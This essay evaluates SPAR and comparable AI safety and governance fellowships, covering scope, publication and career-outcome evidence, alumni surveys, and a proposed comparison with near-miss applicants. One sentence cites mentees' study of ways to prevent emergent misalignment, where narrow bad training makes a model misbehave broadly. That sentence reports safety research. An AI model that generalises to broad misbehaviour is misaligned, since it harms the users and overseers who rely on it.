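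GovAI also runs a remote, part-time program, but it is a course. The twelve-week Policy Program consists of guided self-study, workshops and seminars. Sixteen people completed it in 2025, and 90% of survey respondents said they would strongly recommend it. GovAI's choice of a course is only weak evidence against remote research projects, since it may have wanted to offer something different. But a course gives newcomers a shared grounding in the field, which SPAR's policy mentees have to get from their mentors or on their own.

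### ERA's narrower scope

While SPAR was adding fields, ERA dropped several. It began in 2021 as CERI and trained people to study existential risks in general. *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (nandini, 2023) lists its areas as AI safety, biosecurity, climate change, nuclear war and a miscellaneous category. Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship* (2023) reports that 31 fellows came that summer, each with an individual project.

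ERA limited its Summer 2024 fellowship to AI safety and governance. When a former research manager asked why, ERA first cited Cambridge's supply of AI researchers who could serve as mentors. But it gave more weight to what alumni had gone on to do, and argued that early-career people could have an impact more easily in AI organisations than in established fields such as nuclear policy or climate change.

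Two former research managers doubted parts of this. They said a simple comparison of careers was unfair because there had been more AI fellows and, as one recalled, they had been more senior. There were only seven climate fellows. The former climate manager added that fellows had valued meeting people who worked on other risks, and that some AI fellows might have found similar jobs without ERA. That manager still leaned towards supporting the change, because AI had more junior jobs.

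ERA did not argue that mentored projects had failed in the other fields, so its decision isn't direct evidence against SPAR's expansion. But the point about jobs does apply to SPAR, because a programme can train a good AI welfare researcher in three months and still achieve little if almost nobody is hiring in that field.

ERA has since returned to biosecurity, though only where it overlaps with AI. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes a full-time, eight-week programme with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, a local research group. It first ran in winter 2026, and by that summer it lasted ten weeks, according to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026). Fellows live together, have both a mentor and a research manager, and attend events with the concurrent AI fellows. ERA gave biosecurity its own application process and a specialist partner, while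 SPAR added it to the general round and relied on nine mentors for expertise.

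## Judging whether the training worked

A mentored project can produce useful work, a more capable person, or a career that would not have happened otherwise, but one doesn't guarantee another. A weak mentee can produce a good paper with a strong mentor's help, and a mentee can learn a lot from a project that fails. Someone can also write a good paper, learn a great deal and then take the job they would have got anyway.

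*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for international AI agreements from agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Four of its six authors listed the ERA fellowship as an affiliation. One of them, Tom Reed, went on to the UK AI Security Institute, according to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*. Neither the paper nor the job shows how much Reed learned at ERA, or whether Reed would have reached the institute without the fellowship.

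### Useful work

In machine learning, a conference paper is a fair sign that a project produced something useful. Its main users are other researchers, and its reviewers are also researchers, who can judge the experiments. Reviewers are inconsistent, but their approval is still some evidence of usefulness. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 75% of the 36 scholars in a four-month extension of MATS published results in some form, and 57% of those, or about 15 scholars, had work accepted at a conference.

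MATS wants its policy fellows to produce work such as memos, regulatory comments, technical specifications, comparative analyses and peer-reviewed research, for readers who include regulators and standards bodies. A comment on a draft rule has to arrive before the consultation closes, while a journal article on the same subject may come out a year after the agency has decided. An official may also rely on a memo that never becomes public. A published policy paper therefore shows that the mentee can finish a project, but gives little evidence of whether anyone used it.

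Asking the intended user would be more informative. SPAR could check whether an agency answered a mentee's comment in its final rule, or ask the recipient of a memo what they did with it. This won't always show whether the mentee's work made a difference, because officials often hear the same advice from several groups. For Stansifer's virus-detection project, SPAR could ask whether SecureBio was still using the method six months later. Academic publication is a better sign for some AI welfare work, such as Sebo's report on legal personhood, since scholars are among its main readers.

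SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* lists papers at the leading machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS, coverage in *TIME*, and full-time job offers for mentees. It also says that most projects lead to published papers or preprints. That is hard to reconcile with Kairos's home page from around Fall 2025, which listed "50+" publications. SPAR's first wave and Spring 2025 round together had 64 projects. If the other rounds before then were about as large as the first, the total was well over 100, and fewer than half led to a publication. Kairos may have been using an old figure or leaving out some preprints.

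The results of technical SPAR projects are fairly easy to find. Azarbal and four co-authors, for instance, credit SPAR's Spring 2025 round for their comparison of seven ways to prevent emergent misalignment (when training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely). It is much harder to find public evidence that a non-technical SPAR project was published or used by officials. SPAR's website quotes Noah, a mentee who worked on an overview of systemic economic risks from transformative AI. Noah praises the mentor's guidance and willingness to share contacts, but doesn't mention a publication.

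This is only weak evidence that the policy projects achieved little. SPAR had few of them before Fall 2025, papers take time, and some of the best work may be private. SPAR could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing a list of every project and what, if anything, it produced.

Similar programmes get desk research published. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Machado and colleagues, 2026) was written in the summer cohort of the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, another organisation that trains people for this field. The report lists twelve people who helped check the findings on individual jurisdictions. It also lists who wrote what. Two authors drafted two sections each, another drafted four, and Schwab worked on all ten chapters and led the editing. SPAR's policy teams would do well to include the same breakdown, because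 an employer can learn much more from a section that a mentee wrote than from the mentee's name in a list of authors.

### Better researchers

Most programmes ask participants whether they were satisfied, which is a poor measure of learning. Pivotal, another AI safety research fellowship, reports a quality rating of 8.8 out of 10 but warns in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* that such scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact.

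The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that MATS alumni graded the scholars' research plans, with a median grade of 76 out of 100. The grades give some idea of how good the plans were, but to measure improvement, MATS would also have needed grades for comparable plans from the start of the programme.

Mentors' ratings may also fail to distinguish one skill from another. In the unsigned analysis of its selection process, MATS found that a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows, even though mentors scored four separate qualities. Mentors who like a fellow's work seem to give that fellow higher scores on everything. Such ratings would probably not show that a policy mentee now writes well but still can't choose a research question.

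SPAR could test this by having policy mentees write a two-page memo on an unfamiliar bill in the first week and another in the last. Outside experts could then grade all the memos in random order, without knowing which came first. At three hours each, the memos would take only about 5% of a typical mentee's 130 hours. Some improvement would come from having done the exercise before, so it would help to pay a few rejected applicants to write both memos for comparison.

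### Where fellows go

The largest public dataset on careers is in Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. Clay went through LinkedIn profiles by hand and found 647 current or former fellows of nine programmes: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, IAPS and PIBBSS. Clay picked programmes that seemed able to lead straight to a job, and did not include SPAR.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
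|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |

Clay suggests that ERA may be an earlier step than the others, and thinks it inefficient that one fellow in nine goes on to another fellowship. That may be too harsh, because changing careers can easily take six months and a second fellowship can pay for the rest of the move. For someone leaving a SPAR policy project, a place at GovAI would be a good result.

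Clay also counted how many fellows each pair of programmes shared. The ten pairs with the most shared fellows include SPAR with MATS (13 people) and Apart (5), and GovAI with ERA (13), IAPS (9), Talos (7) and Pivotal (4). GovAI and SPAR are not among those ten pairs, the smallest of which share four people, so they can share four at most. If SPAR alumni were as common at GovAI as at MATS, they would share about seven.

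SPAR may therefore have been a better route into technical fellowships than into governance ones, but the difference is only a few people. SPAR also had few policy projects until Fall 2025, and Clay published the data before the first round to include biosecurity had finished. Clay adds that people are less likely to list less selective programmes on LinkedIn, so the data probably miss some SPAR alumni.

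Public profiles have other gaps that matter more outside technical research. FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* describes a study of American government fellows in which a surprising number were untraceable online within a year. Profiles also go out of date. ERA's page lists former fellow Claire Dennis under GovAI, but a longer profile on the same page gives Microsoft as Dennis's current employer.

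Clay provisionally estimates that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, but had no formal definition of AI safety work and admits to "eyeballing it a bit". GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The two figures aren't comparable, since GovAI doesn't count temporary jobs, graduate study or other kinds of AI safety work.

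### What MATS alumni credit

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The results appear in the same unsigned analysis, which doesn't split the answers by track, so they are much less useful for judging policy training.

When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Connections and résumés mattered most, according to the analysis, although skill was the most common single answer. That conclusion makes more sense if we combine the answers about résumés, connections and references, which total 75 mentions. A remote programme can provide a reference and a line on a résumé, but probably fewer connections.

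The survey's employment figures look wrong. Of the 106 alumni in the table, about 95% were at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs, so at least 81 people would have to belong to both groups. Some do safety work inside a lab, but surely fewer than 81. Clay estimated that only 4.5% of fellows worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

An earlier survey, the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, shows how much missing replies can matter. In 2024, 72 alumni answered, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of them were doing alignment work. The share among all alumni surveyed could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were doing alignment work, to about 90%, if all of them were. The true share is probably well inside that range, but people with good news are more likely to reply.

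None of this shows what would have happened without the programme. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked 17 programmes, including SPAR, MATS and ERA, and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey they based their claims on. Kairos raised its $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

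Thomas-Walters also notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and suspects that such motivated people would have entered the field anyway. By that reasoning, SPAR should have even less effect than MATS, because none of SPAR's mentees get a stipend. But a motivated person may still lack a mentor, particularly in a field as small as AI welfare.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get people into the field sooner, so it can be worthwhile even if most of them would have got there eventually. That is a reasonable defence, but a placement rate can't measure how many months sooner people entered the field.

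If a SPAR mentee gets a policy job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken, the field has gained little. This is more likely when many people apply for few jobs.

### Are there already too many researchers?

A programme that changes people's careers may still be training them for the wrong jobs. In 2025 more than 20 full-time fellowships prepared people for AI safety, and only about three were for people who didn't want to do research. Critics argue that this leaves the field short of policy, leadership and communication skills. Someone who would be excellent in government but is only a decent researcher gets rejected everywhere, and may conclude that the field has no use for them. Employers also treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment, which gives former researchers an advantage even for management jobs.

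The critics can point to a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement closely tied to AI safety. The leaders ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit for. But the survey covered the whole movement, whose needs may differ from those of AI safety.

People who hire in the field reply, reasonably, that policy already has a fair number of training routes, and that leadership has few mainly because nobody knows how to teach it well. They add that technical people can learn to manage on the job, while few managers will go back and learn the mathematics. This last point is convincing for someone who will lead a research team, but much less so for someone who will run events or deal with legislators.

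Another reply is that part-time projects don't have to be research. SPAR could offer more engagement projects, which it has barely tried, though a beginner's mistakes in them can do the host more harm than a bad literature review would.

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the critics. GovAI created its Applied Track and Kairos called for generalists in response to shortages outside research. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, while the field lacks senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers.

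Policy is less clear, because governance organisations publish very little about whom they need. As of spring 2026, roughly 15 to 20 fellowships prepared people for policy work, and at least a few of them accepted fewer people than they had room for. Employers seem to want people who combine technical and policy knowledge, or who have political experience. SPAR can't give people years of political experience, but it can help an engineer write about chip export rules or a lawyer learn what an inspector could measure inside a data centre. Having beginners write more papers on general policy would do less to ease the shortage.

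### A test SPAR could run

*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) shows how to estimate a fellowship's effect. It followed 2,141 fellows and unsuccessful finalists from four American public-sector programmes. Both groups had shown similar interest in government, and the study compared how their careers changed over time. In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job. But 57% of the unsuccessful finalists also worked in government at some point, so the fellowships can't be credited with every fellow's government career.

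SPAR could do something similar by asking mentors, when they pick their teams, to name the two or three people they would have taken next. It would then look up both groups after one and two years. If mentees are ahead after one year but level after two, SPAR mostly sped people up. If the gap lasts, SPAR probably changed what some of them do.

SPAR should publish its definitions of success before it checks anyone's career. For policy, the main outcome could be paid work on AI policy, at least half-time. Whoever does the checking shouldn't know which applicants got a place. Applicants should also agree to the follow-up when they apply, as Thomas-Walters recommends.

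Many people apply to several projects, so someone who narrowly misses one may get into another. SPAR should count that person as accepted. Applicants who narrowly miss SPAR and join MATS or GovAI should stay in the comparison group, because finding another programme is part of what happens to people who don't get into SPAR.

The people mentors choose will still be somewhat better on average, which will make SPAR look more effective than it is. This bias may be modest near the cut-off. In MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, depending on the cohort. When a mentor can't choose between two people for the last place, SPAR could draw lots, which would make that part of the comparison much fairer. Kidd objects to randomising admission because even slightly weaker fellows could waste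 top mentors' time, but drawing lots only for ties avoids most of that problem.

Small sample sizes are a harder problem. Spring 2026 had about three mentees per project, or roughly 135 mentees in policy, 39 in biosecurity and 18 in AI welfare. Suppose SPAR finds an equal number of near-misses in each field, and that after two years 50% of mentees and 35% of near-misses work in the field, a difference of 15 percentage points.

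| Field | Mentees per round | 95% interval for the difference | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 135 | 3 to 27 points | 2 |
| Biosecurity | 39 | −7 to 37 points | 5 |
| AI welfare | 18 | −17 to 47 points | 10 |

The last column gives the rounds needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, which takes about 170 people in each group. At two rounds a year, AI welfare would need five years of recruitment and then two more of waiting. It could take longer because jobs in the field are scarce. If 10% of mentees and 5% of near-misses found a job in it, each group would need more than 400 people.

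Detecting an effect as large as the one Linos and colleagues found would take only about 40 people per group, so a single biosecurity round would nearly be enough. But the fellows they studied spent one or two years working inside government, and a part-time remote project will probably have a much smaller effect.

SPAR could get biosecurity results sooner by pooling its data with ERA and MATS, provided they all use the same definitions. For AI welfare, two outside experts could read the work from all six Spring 2026 projects in a few days and ask each mentor what the mentees contributed, which would be better than waiting for a statistical comparison.
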